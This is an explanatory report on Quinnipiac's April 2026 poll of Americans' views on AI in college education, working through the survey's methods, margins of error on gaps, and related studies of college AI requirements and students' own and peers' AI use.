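# Quinnipiac's April 2026 findings on Americans' views of AI in college education

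## How the April 2026 survey was done and how precise it is

In April 2026, interviewers for the Quinnipiac University Poll, which is run by a private university in Connecticut, telephoned 1,210 adults across the United States. They asked about higher education, including whether a degree is worth its cost, whether foreign students are good for the country, and how much the government should lend to students. The poll published the results on 22 April in *Americans Want College Students Taught AI But Wary of AI Use* (2026). Four of the questions were about artificial intelligence (AI). The table gives the totals for these, with the wording shortened. "No opinion" includes people who did not know and people who did not answer.

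| Question | Answers | No opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Q32. How important is it that colleges teach students to use AI? | Very important 42%, somewhat important 32%, not so important 9%, not important at all 14% | 3% |
| Q33. Are students more likely to use AI to learn, or to avoid learning? | To help them learn 42%, to help them avoid learning 47% | 11% |
| Q34. Should colleges use AI tools in screening applications? | Support 30%, oppose 59% | 10% |
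| Q35. Should colleges use AI to tutor students? | Support 44%, oppose 52% | 5% |

The screening figures add up to 99% and the tutoring figures to 101% because Quinnipiac rounds each one separately. The 74% for teaching AI combines the "very important" and "somewhat important" responses. Fewer than half of respondents chose "very important".

### How Quinnipiac reached its respondents

Quinnipiac conducted the interviews from Thursday 9 April to Monday 13 April. Live interviewers called landlines and cell phones using random digit dialing, which generates phone numbers at random instead of taking them from a directory, so unlisted numbers can come up as easily as listed ones. People could not volunteer to take part, which matters because a margin of error is meaningful only when the sample is chosen at random.

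The best guide to the finer details is Quinnipiac's usual practice, which the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) described for a survey of 1,316 adults a month later, from 14 to 18 May. For that survey, the sampling company Dynata drew separate samples of landline and cell phone numbers and spread both across the country's regions by area code. Only a tenth of the interviews (132) were on landlines. On landline calls, interviewers asked for the adult in the household with the next birthday, to avoid over-representing people who usually answer the phone. Respondents could choose English or Spanish. According to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *Methodology* page, interviewers, some of whom are students, call from 5 to 9 p.m. on weekdays, with additional hours at weekends, and try an unanswered number at least three times.

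The people who answer such calls do not match the population, so pollsters weight the answers, counting some respondents as more than one person and others as less, to correct the sample's proportions. In May, the Quinnipiac University Poll weighted its sample by region, gender, age, education and race to match Census data, and by whether a household had a landline, cell phones or both. It also weighted by party, based on its own recent polls, and by the result of the 2024 presidential election. On its general methodology page, Quinnipiac says only that it "may" use these two political measures. It probably used them in April too, but the May methodology sheet is not enough to confirm that.

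Quinnipiac's weighting reduced the share of degree holders in the April sample. Of the 1,210 people interviewed by phone, 654, or 54%, had at least an associate's degree (the two-year college degree). The tables show that 70% of degree holders had a job, compared with 54% of people without a degree and 60% of the whole sample. Those three figures fit together only if degree holders make up about four in ten of the sample after weighting. People who had been through college were evidently easier to reach or more willing to talk.

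### Two surveys, three weeks apart

Quinnipiac had already polled Americans on AI in March, and some accounts confuse the two surveys. The March survey, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), came out on 30 March. Quinnipiac interviewed a separate sample of 1,397 adults between 19 and 23 March, and the margin of error is ±3.3 points. The survey covered AI in general, including jobs, military targeting and data centers, and Quinnipiac ran it with the university's business school and its school of computing and engineering. On education, interviewers asked whether AI would do more harm than good. A figure of 74% appears in both surveys, which probably adds to the confusion. In March it was the share who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. Another survey, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026),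 has the same main title as the March one but is dated 30 September.

The April interviews almost certainly produced the results for two releases. On 15 April, a week before the higher education results, the Quinnipiac University Poll published *Majority of Voters Blame Trump for Recent Rise in Gas Prices* (2026), on President Trump and the war with Iran. Both releases give the interview dates as 9 to 13 April. The questions in the first are numbered 1 to 10, and the higher education questions are numbered 11 to 41. Quinnipiac explains in its May sheet that it numbers questions in the order it asks them and continues the numbering in later releases.

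The March survey followed the same pattern. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *More Voters Think War With Iran Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026) contains questions 1 to 15 from the survey of 19 to 23 March, and the AI questions start at question 16. The paired releases have different sample sizes because Quinnipiac reported the political questions for registered voters only (1,028 in April) and the other questions for all adults.

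### What respondents had heard before the AI questions

The AI questions came late in a long telephone call. Registered voters had already given their views on Trump's presidency, the price of gasoline, and his threat to destroy Iran's "whole civilization" unless it let ships through the Strait of Hormuz. Before the AI questions, they were also asked from a set of 21 numbered questions on higher education. No one heard all 21, because some went only to degree holders and others depended on an earlier answer. Counting a follow-up question on foreign students, a person with a degree would have answered about 18 and a person without one about 13. Everyone rated how well colleges educate their students and judged whether colleges improve or damage students' ability to think independently, their political views and their personal values.

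Earlier questions in a survey can change the answers to later ones by bringing something to mind. Pew Research Center's guidance on question order distinguishes contrast effects, which push the answers to two questions further apart, from assimilation effects, which bring them closer together. In a study of affirmative action cited by The Journalist's Resource, fewer people supported programs for women after being asked about programs for racial minorities.

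The order of the questions in the April survey could have made answers about AI more or less favorable. Interviewers asked whether students use AI to avoid learning just before they asked about AI screening and AI tutoring, which may have lowered respondents' opinions of AI tutors. But the first AI question was whether students should be taught to use AI, and respondents who called that very important may have answered later questions more favorably to stay consistent. The published figures cannot show whether either effect occurred, because Quinnipiac reports only one question order and one set of totals. To find out, it would have had to ask a random half of respondents the questions in a different order and compare the two halves.

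Question order matters more when Quinnipiac's results are compared with other polls. Suppose another pollster asks the tutoring question at the start of an interview and finds 45% opposed, compared with Quinnipiac's 52%. Opinion may have changed since April, or the earlier questions in Quinnipiac's survey may have affected its result. For this reason, Pew Research Center advises pollsters who want to measure change to keep a question's wording the same and ask it at a similar point in the questionnaire.

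The April questions, as published, also contain no definition of AI. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll began its AI questions by defining AI as "technology that enables computers to complete tasks that humans typically do", with creating text and images and making decisions as examples. The April poll first mentions AI in Q32, using only the abbreviation. Some respondents will have thought of a chatbot and others of any software that sorts and scores. That difference matters considerably for a question about screening applications. Even with the definition, 19% of the March respondents felt they knew hardly anything about AI.

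The questions about screening and tutoring also differed slightly in wording. Interviewers asked whether people "support or oppose" AI tools in screening, but whether they "would" support or oppose AI tutoring. This made screening sound like an existing practice and tutoring like a proposal, though respondents may not have noticed the difference.

### The margin of error, worked through

Quinnipiac attaches a margin of error of ±3.5 percentage points to the April results and adds that this includes the design effect. A margin of error describes what chance does to a sample. If Quinnipiac repeated the survey many times, each time with a fresh random sample, about 95% of the results would fall within 3.5 points of the figure it would get by interviewing every adult in the country. For a simple random sample, in which everyone has the same chance of selection and every answer counts equally,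 the formula is

margin = 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n]

where p is the share of respondents who give an answer and n is the number of interviews. The margin is widest when p is 50%, and pollsters usually quote it at that value. With 1,210 interviews it comes to 2.8 points.

Quinnipiac's figure is larger because of the weighting. When some answers count for more than others, the result depends more on fewer people and varies more from one sample to the next. The design effect is the factor by which this raises the variance. In an example from *MOE*, an online calculator from the polling firm Langer Research, 1,000 interviews with a design effect of 1.5 have an effective sample size of 667, meaning they are only as precise as 667 unweighted interviews. The margin of error grows from 3.1 points to 3.8.

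Quinnipiac gives no figure for the April design effect, but the formula also runs backward:

effective sample size = (1.96 × 0.5 / 0.035)² = 28² = 784

design effect = 1,210 / 784 ≈ 1.5

The 1,210 interviews measure public opinion about as precisely as 784 unweighted ones would. Because the 3.5-point margin of error is rounded, the effective sample size could be anywhere from about 762 to 807. The same calculation gives a design effect of about 1.6 for Quinnipiac's March and May surveys, so April was not unusual. Quinnipiac deserves credit for including the design effect. Many public polls leave it out, as Langer Research notes, and so look more precise than they are.

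### Which answers are really ahead

The margin of error of ±3.5 percentage points applies to each percentage separately. The gap between two opposing answers, such as 47% and 42%, has a larger margin, because a sample that happens to include too many people on one side probably includes too few on the other.

Le, Diop and Al-Emadi (2013), in *Practical Guidance on Calculating Sampling Error in Election Polls*, show how to work it out. Take Q33 and give every respondent a score: +1 for "avoid learning", −1 for "help them learn", 0 for no opinion. The average score is then the gap, 0.47 − 0.42 = 0.05. The variance of the scores is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. Squaring turns each −1 into a 1, so the average of the squares is simply the share of people who picked either side, p1 + p2. This gives

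margin on the gap = 1.96 × √[(p1 + p2 − (p1 − p2)²)/n]

For Q33, where n is 784, the calculation is 1.96 × √[(0.89 − 0.0025)/784], or 6.6 points. The table shows the same calculation for all four questions.

| Question | Gap in the survey | Margin on the gap | Range for the true gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching AI: important 74%, not important 23% | 51 points | ±5.9 | 45 to 57 |
| Students' use: avoid learning 47%, help learn 42% | 5 points | ±6.6 | −2 to 12 |
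| AI screening: oppose 59%, support 30% | 29 points | ±6.3 | 23 to 35 |
| AI tutoring: oppose 52%, support 44% | 8 points | ±6.8 | 1 to 15 |

The survey shows no clear lead on whether Americans think students use AI to learn or to avoid learning. The true gap could be 12 points, or "help them learn" could be slightly ahead. Even without the design effect, a sample of 1,210 has a margin of error of 5.3 points on the gap, which is larger than the 5-point gap itself. If Americans were evenly divided, a sample like this one would still show a gap of 5 points or more, in either direction, about one time in seven. With the same design effect, Quinnipiac would have needed about 2,100 interviews for a 5-point gap to exceed the margin of error.

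The tutoring result is closer. Opponents lead by 8 points, 52% to 44%, which is about a point more than the margin of error for the gap. Even if the unrounded figures were 51.5% and 44.5%, and the effective sample size were at the bottom of its range, the gap would be 7.0 points and its margin 6.9. So more Americans probably oppose AI tutoring than support it. The survey doesn't establish that more than half oppose it, because 52% plus or minus 3.5 points is a range of 48.5% to 55.5%. Since some people have no opinion, opponents could lead without being a majority, for example by 49% to 46%.

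Opponents of screening lead by at least 23 points even after allowing for the margin of error. Their 59% share would still be a majority, as would the 74% who think it is important to teach students AI.

A quicker method leads to the same conclusions here. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* recommends roughly doubling the reported margin to judge a lead, which gives 7 points for the April survey. Doubling works when nearly everyone picks one of the two answers, as in these questions. It is too strict for a race with many candidates, where the top two together may have only half of the respondents.

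All these margins on gaps are approximate. Le and colleagues' formula is exact only for a simple random sample, and using the effective sample size in place of n only approximates a calculation from the individual interviews and their weights. A single design effect for the whole survey will also be somewhat too large for some questions and too small for others. These approximations might matter for a gap that exceeds its margin by one point, but they could not matter for a gap of 29 points.

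### Errors outside the margin

The margin of error covers only chance in drawing the sample. It does not cover error from missing the people who never pick up or who hang up, and the May sheet gives no response rate for that survey. Weighting corrects for differences that a pollster knows about and can measure, such as the surplus of degree holders in April, but it can miss others. Pew Research Center's *Why and how we’re weighting surveys for past presidential vote* reports that, without an adjustment for how people had voted, the center's 2025 surveys tended to contain slightly too many Kamala Harris voters relative to Trump voters. Pew could detect this by comparing its samples with the election result, but there is no official count of Americans who like or dislike AI. If people who are wary of new technology are also warier of strangers on the phone, the April figures are off by an amount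 nobody can calculate.

Live interviews introduce another kind of error. Pew Research Center warns that respondents may be less than candid with an interviewer about controversial matters, or may answer in a way that makes them look good. Quinnipiac's interviewers include students, so some respondents may have been talking to a student when asked whether students use AI to get out of learning. If this affected their answers, politeness would presumably have lowered the 47% figure, though this is guesswork.

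The total size of these other errors is hard to know for a question of opinion. Election polls can be checked against the vote, and Pew Research Center estimates that their real margin of error is often about double the reported one. A survey on colleges is only loosely comparable, but if the margins in the table doubled, to between 12 and 14 points, the large majority for teaching AI and the large lead against AI screening would still be clear, while the lead against AI tutoring would not.

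### Who pays for the poll

Quinnipiac University pays for all of the poll's work. The poll belongs to the university's Office of Marketing and Communications, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *About* page. The university also teaches AI, so the finding that 74% of Americans want students to learn AI is convenient for it. Quinnipiac University's *Quinnipiac preparing students for success with AI* (2025) describes an AI minor that began in fall 2024, a redesigned master's degree in applied AI and business analytics, and an introductory computing course rebuilt around AI. In it, a business professor calls bringing AI into the curriculum "an absolute necessity". The article opens with results from the poll's April 2025 survey on AI, so the university has used its polling to introduce its AI courses before.

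Quinnipiac is fairly open about its polling. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Quinnipiac University Poll describes itself as independent, calls its surveys a public service and rules out working for candidates or organizations. It is a charter member of the Transparency Initiative of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, the professional body for American pollsters. Members have to disclose how they weighted a survey and whether the margin of error takes the design effect into account. For the April survey, Quinnipiac published the wording of every question and the totals, which people outside the university need to check which leads are real.

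The results do not look tailored to promote AI on campus, since 59% opposed AI screening and the headline included the word "wary." If the university's interest influenced the survey, it more likely did so through the choice of questions. The interviewers asked how important it is to teach students to use AI, but not what colleges should teach less of to make room for it.

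## Should colleges teach students to use AI?

The question about teaching produced the widest agreement of the four AI questions in the April survey. The Quinnipiac University Poll asked how important it is that college and university students "be taught how to use AI", and 74% said it was very important (42%) or somewhat important (32%). The majority therefore depends on people who answered "somewhat important". Those who disagreed more often chose the stronger answer, with 14% saying "not important at all" and 9% "not so important".

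### What "taught how to use AI" could mean

Respondents might have taken the question to mean teaching students to write prompts (the instructions people give a chatbot), check a chatbot's answers, use the AI software of a particular profession, or recognize when not to use AI. Someone who cared only about teaching students when not to use AI could have given the same answer, "very important", as someone who wanted every student to automate office work. Quinnipiac asked no follow-up question that would distinguish them.

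Instructors and employers also disagree about which AI skills are important. For *AI Skills for College Graduates*, the research organization Ithaka S+R surveyed 500 instructors at four-year colleges from 13 to 24 April 2026, as Quinnipiac was finishing its interviews. The instructors rated 26 AI skills from a list that HiBob, a human resources technology company, had already put to employers, including 200 in the United States. On average, the two groups agreed on the importance of only one skill, setting realistic expectations for work done with AI. Instructors gave the highest ratings to responsible use, checking output and knowing the limits of one's expertise, while employers cared more about workflows and automation.

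Columbia University's *aiX Weekly* (2026), a newsletter that the AI model Claude compiles and a statistics professor reviews, distinguishes between teaching with AI, teaching how to use AI, and teaching about AI. Its example is a class that asks a chatbot to summarize a historical document. If the aim is to learn history, the summary helps students understand the document. If the aim is to learn to use AI, they rewrite the prompt and judge which summary is better. If the aim is to learn about AI, they look for what the model left out or distorted and ask why.

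Taken literally, Quinnipiac's question covers only teaching students how to use AI. AI tutoring is teaching with AI, so a person can consistently favor lessons in AI use, as 74% do, and oppose AI tutors, as 52% do. None of the April questions covered teaching about AI, which doesn't require students to use a chatbot. Oberlin College in Ohio began offering a minor of this kind, in critical AI studies, in fall 2026.

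Respondents could also call AI lessons important without giving anything up or deciding whether colleges should require them. Many people would call first aid important for students but wouldn't want to make it a graduation requirement.

### What young adults wanted from colleges

A survey seven months earlier came closer to asking what colleges should do. The research firm Generation Lab interviewed 1,214 Americans aged 18 to 34 online from 5 to 13 September 2025 for American University's Sine Institute of Policy & Politics. The institute announced the results on 28 October, according to The Eagle's *Sine Institute Poll finds many young Americans believe in importance of learning* (2025). Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *Young Americans Want AI Training* reported that 72% rated training in responsible AI use as at least somewhat important.

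That is very close to Quinnipiac's 74%, but the questions differ. Kogod School of Business' *AI and Career Readiness* says the Sine respondents rated how important "learning to use AI responsibly" was for their career and life readiness. The word "responsibly" makes the item easier to endorse, even for people who dislike AI. Quinnipiac's April question didn't include that word, and 66% of respondents in the same age group said teaching AI use was important.

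Some accounts also overstated how important respondents considered the training. The poll's figure included everyone who called it "at least somewhat important", but The Eagle, American University's student newspaper, wrote that 72% believed AI "needs to be taught in school", and Poets&Quants for Undergrads opened its article by calling the training "essential".

Support was lower for specific measures. Sixty percent supported hiring and training more qualified AI instructors, and 49% supported using AI for more personalized learning and tutoring. Poets&Quants for Undergrads reports that "significant numbers" also favored required AI training for first-year students and new AI majors.

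The survey's organizers also emphasized that 78% of respondents said their high school had given AI little attention or had discouraged or prohibited it. Much of this is explained by age, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022, when most respondents over 21 had already left high school. Kogod, American University's business school, was a partner in the survey and offers an AI major, minor and graduate degree, so it gains from the conclusion that young people need more AI education.

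### What colleges require

Ohio State University was early to apply an AI requirement to all its undergraduates, who number more than 45,000, according to Axios' *How Ohio State is making AI part of every major* (2025). The plan covers students due to graduate in 2029 or later, the first of whom arrived in fall 2025. According to Ohio State University's *AI Fluency* page, they all take a first-year Launch Seminar with three AI modules, which cover how generative AI works, how to use it effectively and ethically, and how to use it thoughtfully through the rest of college. Further workshops are optional. Students usually apply AI to their own field in the second and third years and may finish with an AI project in the fourth, according to the university's *AI Fluency for Students*.

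Purdue University in Indiana requires students who entered in fall 2026 to take one course that meets its "AI working competency" requirement, which its trustees approved in December 2025. The university's *Purdue’s AI competency graduation requirement begins in every undergraduate degree program* lists 22 qualifying courses, worth one to four credits each. In a food science course, students work through industry cases, then develop and present an AI-based solution to a practical problem. Another option is a sociology course in AI literacy with room for 2,500 students, according to The Washington Times (2026).

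Both universities have set six learning outcomes, which the table groups and shortens. Purdue's come from a presentation to its University Senate by its senior vice provost, Oliver-Jischke (2026), in *Teaching and Learning*.

| Area | Ohio State | Purdue |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding AI | Explain basic concepts such as machine learning; explain how inputs affect the quality of outputs; explore benefits and limits in the field | Identify what current AI does well and badly in the field, and how it could change existing methods |
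| Using AI | Use AI tools for a task and check the results; design a new application | Use and compare several AI technologies; support decisions with critical thinking about AI's output |
| Ethics and openness | Explore ethical, legal and environmental effects and recommend responsible uses | Recognize ethical trade-offs; explain clearly how and why one used AI |
| Keeping up | None | Evaluate new developments and plan how to keep pace with them |

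Neither list is mainly about operating a chatbot, and Purdue says that teaching students to operate AI tools is not the focus. People who told Quinnipiac that students should learn "how to use AI" may have meant something more practical.

The requirement also displaces less other coursework than it could. A Purdue degree still takes 120 credits, and faculty put much of the AI content into existing courses. A student can meet the requirement with a one-credit course, which is less than 1% of the degree.

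Assessment is the least developed part of both programs. At Purdue it happens in whichever course the student chooses, so a botany student and a finance student do different work for the same competency. At Ohio State, each degree program's plan had to show which courses would cover the six outcomes and could note whether those courses would assess them. Ohio State's *2025-2026 AI Fluency Roadmap Report* counts more than 106 of these plans. After the first students had enrolled, the university was still asking its 12 undergraduate colleges how they might measure students' progress.

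Miami University, also in Ohio, is leaving more to its departments. *All academic departments at Miami to integrate artificial intelligence into the curriculum* (2026) describes a program that began in fall 2026 with one major in each of 13 volunteer departments. Another 15 departments join during 2027 and the last 21 in the 2027–28 academic year. In speech pathology, the introductory course covers what AI is and how the profession may use it. Seniors in the clinic course learn to document patients' treatment sessions with AI and take responsibility for the result.

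Other colleges start with first-year students. Indiana University's business school requires all freshmen to take one AI course in the fall and another in the spring (Indiana Public Media, *IU, Purdue add AI requirements to curriculum ahead of new school year*, 2026). Cornell has introduced an AI literacy program for all first-year undergraduates (The Cornell Daily Sun, *Cornell Launches AI Critical Literacy Program for All First-Year Undergraduate Students*, 2026). Such requirements still seem to be exceptions. Instructors in Ithaka S+R's survey tended to disagree that their institutions expected graduates to be even moderately proficient with AI, and 53% of students in a Gallup survey with the Lumina Foundation said their college discourages or bans AI (Route Fifty, *Surveys highlight AI’s growth, uncertain future in higher education*).

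### Who will teach it

*The AI Challenge* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,057 US faculty that the American Association of Colleges and Universities (AAC&U) and Elon University conducted in late 2025. In the survey, 68% said their school was not very or not at all prepared to get faculty ready for teaching and mentoring with generative AI, and 59% said the same about preparing students for the future.

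Instructors often want help with AI. Route Fifty reported on a survey of 94,000 students, faculty and staff at California State University, in which 70% of faculty and half of students called for formal AI training. One instructor told Ithaka S+R that their institution had declared AI literacy a top priority and then done nothing, leaving them "100% unqualified" to teach it.

Ohio State has trained 160 instructors to deliver the new seminar material, and more than 1,500 people have taken part in professional learning on AI fluency. Ohio State University (2026) announced that faculty and staff who earn a teaching endorsement in the subject by August 2027 can receive $300 toward professional development. The participation figures measure attendance, and instructors could attend without changing how they teach. Kogod, by contrast, reported that the share of its faculty who had brought AI into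 their classes rose from half in spring 2025 to 90% that fall, after workshops and one-on-one support.

### The case for teaching AI use

Supporters of teaching students to use AI usually cite jobs first. Axios' *College AI use spikes* describes a survey of 483 Kogod students that the school published in August 2026. Over three years, the share of job interviews that included questions about AI rose from 11.6% to 42.6%, and the share of students who used AI regularly rose from 6.2% to 29%. The students wanted more structured preparation for using AI at work. However, they all attend one business school, and employers may ask future accountants about AI more often than they ask future nurses.

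The survey also cannot show whether taking an AI course helps anyone get hired. Nir Kshetri, a management professor at the University of North Carolina at Greensboro, told The Washington Times that unemployment among graduates aged 23 to 27 had risen from 3.25% in 2019 to 4.59% in 2025, and attributed the increase to AI. Those two rates alone cannot show that AI was the cause, because other things also changed in those six years. Kshetri also thinks employers want people who can build and oversee AI systems. If he is right, a short introduction to AI may not help graduates much. Instructors in Ithaka S+R's survey seldom taught the workflow and automation skills that employers valued. Pham (2026), in *Knowing how to use AI tools is not the same as knowing*, argues that colleges should design AI programs with employers and judge them by what students can do afterward.

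Another argument is that unless everyone is taught to use AI, the skills will go to people who already have advantages. In the Sine survey, 38% of young adults used AI regularly, but only 24% of those not on a path to college did. Insight Into Academia's *Higher Education Races to Keep Up With a Technology* cites research in which students who were the first in their family to attend college were less confident about when AI use is appropriate. A required course reaches these students, while an elective mostly attracts those already interested, but even a required course doesn't help people who never enroll. Zach Kinzler of BoodleBox, which sells an AI platform, warned in The Washington Times that poorer colleges might widen the gap by copying the language of Purdue's requirement without the infrastructure behind it.

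The case for teaching students to use AI safely does not depend on forecasts about jobs. Students already use AI, often where their college discourages it, and if the college teaches them nothing about it, they have to work out the AI's errors alone. Casey Evans, Kogod's interim dean, described to Axios an exercise in which an instructor gives an assignment to an AI system, tells the class that the result would earn a C, and discusses with them how to turn it into an A. This seems a sensible way to teach judgment, but colleges have adopted such lessons faster than they have tested them. Shillcock (2025), in *Study shows AI's negative effects*, reported that Ohio State had not studied AI's effect on learning before it launched its plan.

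### The case against, and the replies

AI tools change quickly, and a student who learned to write prompts in fall 2025 will graduate in 2029. Purdue says that its courses do not center on any one product, that students must learn to keep pace with new developments, and that it will update the requirement. This approach works well for habits such as checking a claim against several sources, but less well for automation, where the skills depend more on particular software. The most durable skills may therefore not be the ones employers most want. Colleges may also find it difficult to stay independent of products, since Purdue has a five-year agreement with Google for access to its AI tools, and Ohio State University announced its own Google partnership in September 2026.

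A deeper objection is that students should learn the basics of a subject first. Someone who cannot do statistics cannot tell whether a chatbot has done them correctly. Oliver-Jischke, who leads Purdue's program, agrees that students need the basics. She told Indiana Public Media that AI "can't just be a crutch" and is of little use to a student who cannot evaluate its output. In the survey by AAC&U and Elon University, 95% of faculty said that generative AI would make students rely on it too much.

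The objection applies more to when colleges teach AI than to whether they should. First-year students can learn how a language model works and why it makes mistakes, but they know too little about their field to catch the subtler ones. Miami's speech pathology department has planned for this by leaving clinical use until senior year. Ohio State also starts with general concepts, and it plans to keep AI out of some courses entirely. A Purdue student, by contrast, can meet the whole requirement in an entry-level course such as Introduction to Plant Science.

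Some faculty object to AI lessons altogether. Several instructors told Ithaka S+R that they disapproved of AI and would not take part in its survey, so the results are probably too favorable to AI. One respondent wrote that the most important skill was knowing how "to disable and resist AI". Others object to how administrators introduce it. McLean (2026), in *How to navigate AI adoption*, quotes an instructor who said that AI "can't just be implemented one way from the top". At Rollins College in Florida, faculty have struggled to agree on whether and how to add an AI competency to general education.

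Colleges have mostly responded by giving instructors a choice. Miami began with volunteers, and its departments decide what AI competence means in their field. Ohio State lets every instructor decide whether to use AI in a course. That addresses much of the objection to orders from above, but it makes it harder for Ohio State to keep its promise that every 2029 graduate will be fluent in AI, because enough instructors in every major will have to choose to teach it.

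## Do students use AI to learn or to avoid learning?

The case for teaching students to use AI is weaker if they mostly use it to get out of work. Quinnipiac asked respondents whether college students more often use AI "to help them learn or to help them avoid learning", and 47% said to avoid learning, while 42% said to learn. The 5-point gap is within the margin of error, so the public is about evenly divided. Another 11% had no opinion, the highest share for any of the four AI questions.

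### A question about other people

Most respondents were not college students, so they had to judge from news stories, relatives and colleagues, or their own experience with chatbots. Q33 therefore measures what people think of how students use AI, and students' actual use could be better or worse than people think.

Interviewers also didn't offer "both" as an answer. A student might ask a chatbot to explain a theorem, then have it write a discussion post for another class. Respondents who pictured that student had to choose one answer or decline to answer, and some of them may be among the 11%. The phrase "more likely" in the question is also ambiguous, because it could refer to the number of students, the number of occasions or the habits of a typical student.

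The question is also ambiguous between purpose and effect. Students usually open a chatbot to finish an assignment, not to avoid learning, and they may not notice that they learn less as a result. A respondent who thinks AI harms students' learning but doesn't think students are lazy would probably still have chosen "avoid learning" as the closer of the two answers.

### What students report about themselves and their peers

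Students are better placed to answer this question than the general public. For *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026) surveyed three groups of students between June and September 2026 about their own AI use and other people's. Two groups were from Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, where both researchers work: 1,201 undergraduates, about a quarter of the student body, and 332 incoming students. The third was a national sample of 1,003 students at four-year colleges, which the survey company College Pulse drew from its own panel and weighted to match the student population. The national sample did not include community college students.

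The table gives the national results for six tasks, which Whitford (2026) reported in the Inside Higher Ed article *Students Say They Don’t Use AI in Harmful Ways, but Peers Do*.

| Task | Use AI for it themselves | Say their peers do | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining difficult concepts | 61% | 58% | −3 points |
| Outlining papers or projects | 35% | 50% | 15 |
| Summarizing assigned readings | 39% | 60% | 21 |
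| Drafting essays | 23% | 54% | 31 |
| Solving problem sets without taking time to understand the answers | 11% | 49% | 38 |
| Pasting AI text into assignments with little editing or reflection | 8% | 50% | 42 |

The difference between what students said about themselves and what they said about their peers is larger for tasks that look worse. Their answers about themselves suggest that the answer to Quinnipiac's question would be "help them learn", since far more of them get explanations from AI than copy from it. But they described explanations (58%) as only slightly more common among their peers than drafted essays (54%) or pasted text (50%). That is much closer to the public's even split on Q33, which asked only about other people.

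### Why peers look worse

Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon think some students are hiding their own misuse, which is hard to doubt, since admitting to copying is unpleasant even in a survey. According to Dartmouth (2026), the students answered questions about their peers before questions about themselves. That order may have made it easier to admit misuse, since they had just described it as common, or it may have encouraged them to distinguish themselves from their peers.

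Students may also overestimate how much others misuse AI. The University of Michigan's Center for Research on Learning and Teaching found a similar pattern in its *Results of the Fall 2025 U-M Undergraduate Student GenAI Sentiment Survey*. Only 20% of respondents said they always or usually use AI, but 74% believed their peers use it that often. While 78% said they always or usually follow AI policies, 80% thought their peers do so sometimes at most. The center considers it equally likely that students misjudge each other or under-report their own behavior. It compares the result with research in which students believed their peers drank more alcohol than they did. The sample was not representative, because instructors volunteered to pass the survey to their classes, and 40% of respondents came from the business school.

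A third explanation, which doesn't require students to be dishonest or mistaken, is that some may have taken a question about "peers" to mean anyone they know. Suppose that 8% of students paste in AI text and that each student knows the habits of eight others. If the students who paste are scattered at random, the chance that none of those eight does so is 0.92⁸, or 51%. The other 49% of students would know at least one person who does, which is close to the 50% of the national sample who said their peers do this.

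Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon considered a similar explanation, that students report the worst behavior they have seen rather than the typical behavior. They could not rule it out, but they noted that the figures for self and peers match well on other questions. The clearest example is using AI to explain concepts, which 61% of students said they do and 58% said their peers do. If 61% do it, nearly everyone with eight friends would know someone who does, so students cannot have taken "peers" to mean "anyone I know" for every task. They could still have read it that way for misuse, because people are more likely to talk about a classmate who handed in a chatbot's essay than one who asked it to explain a theorem.

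Researchers can reduce under-reporting by asking sensitive questions indirectly. In a list experiment, the best-known way to do this, half of the respondents see a list of harmless statements and the other half see the same list with a sensitive one added. Respondents say only how many statements are true of them. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share to whom the sensitive statement applies, without identifying anyone. *College student AI (mis)use by major/field* (Reid, 2026) discusses a *Science* study of 95,000 students at 20 public research universities, for which Chirikov, Smirnov and Kizilcec used an indirect method. One of the researchers told Kapoor, a writer at UC Berkeley, that the data were two years old. The researcher also said the estimates of misuse were conservative, because students had to recognize when their AI use was against the rules. Asking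 indirectly does not correct for students who don't know the rules.

How to interpret Q33 depends on how much each explanation contributes. If students mostly under-report, AI's bad reputation is closer to the truth than their own accounts. If they mostly overestimate each other, the public probably overestimates them too, since it has even less information. The Dartmouth data cannot separate the two explanations.

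A student who wrongly believes that half the class is copying has a reason to start, so this belief could become more accurate over time. In the national sample, 39% felt they had to use AI because their peers do, and 70% said AI had made take-home work unfair. Among Dartmouth's incoming students, who had not yet met their classmates, only 14% felt this peer pressure. Dartmouth suggests that colleges relieve the pressure by telling students what their peers report.

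### The reasons students give

Gallup's *AI Is Routine for College Students, Despite Campus Limits* reports on a larger survey that asked students why they use AI. Gallup and the Lumina Foundation conducted the online survey in October 2025 with 3,801 students working toward associate or bachelor's degrees. Of these students, 57% used AI in their coursework at least weekly, and about one in five used it daily. The students came from an opt-in panel, so the survey has no meaningful margin of error. Use has probably grown since then. In a spring 2026 survey by Henricksen and Gallagher at a single university, 84% of students used generative AI at least weekly, according to the blog post *Research paper* (2026).

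Understanding complex material was the most important reason for using AI. Nearly nine in ten students who used AI at least monthly called it important, and 46% called it extremely important. Saving time on assignments and getting better grades came close behind, with large majorities calling each important. Many students, probably most, must therefore have given both a learning reason and a time-saving one, an answer Q33 did not allow.

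Saving time is not always avoiding learning. A biology student who has AI format a bibliography loses little, while one who has it interpret the results of a lab exercise may lose the point of the exercise. The tasks in Gallup's survey show the same mixture:

- 64% used AI daily or weekly for help with coursework they did not understand.
- 60% used it that often to check answers.
- 54% used it to edit their writing, and 54% to summarize lectures or notes.
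- 36% used it to write papers.

These percentages presumably cover only students who use AI, since 64% of all students could not be getting weekly help from AI if only 57% use it weekly.

The 36% for writing papers is well above the 23% in the Dartmouth study who said they draft essays with AI, and several times the 8% who said they paste in its text. The studies cover different populations, but the difference in wording probably matters more. "Writing papers" with AI could include improving a paragraph. The question about pasting text "with little editing or reflection" reads as an accusation, which people tend to deny.

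Colleges also disagree about what students are allowed to do. In Gallup's survey, 53% of students said their college discourages AI use (42%) or bans it (11%). Another 35% said their college encourages AI use with limits, and 7% said it encourages free use. Rules vary within a college too. Among the Michigan students, 61% had come across a course that banned all AI use, and 18% had come across one that allowed it for all purposes. The same request to a chatbot can be an assigned exercise in one course and misconduct in another, so rule violations are a poor measure of how often students use AI to avoid learning.

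### Cheating, and what counts as cheating

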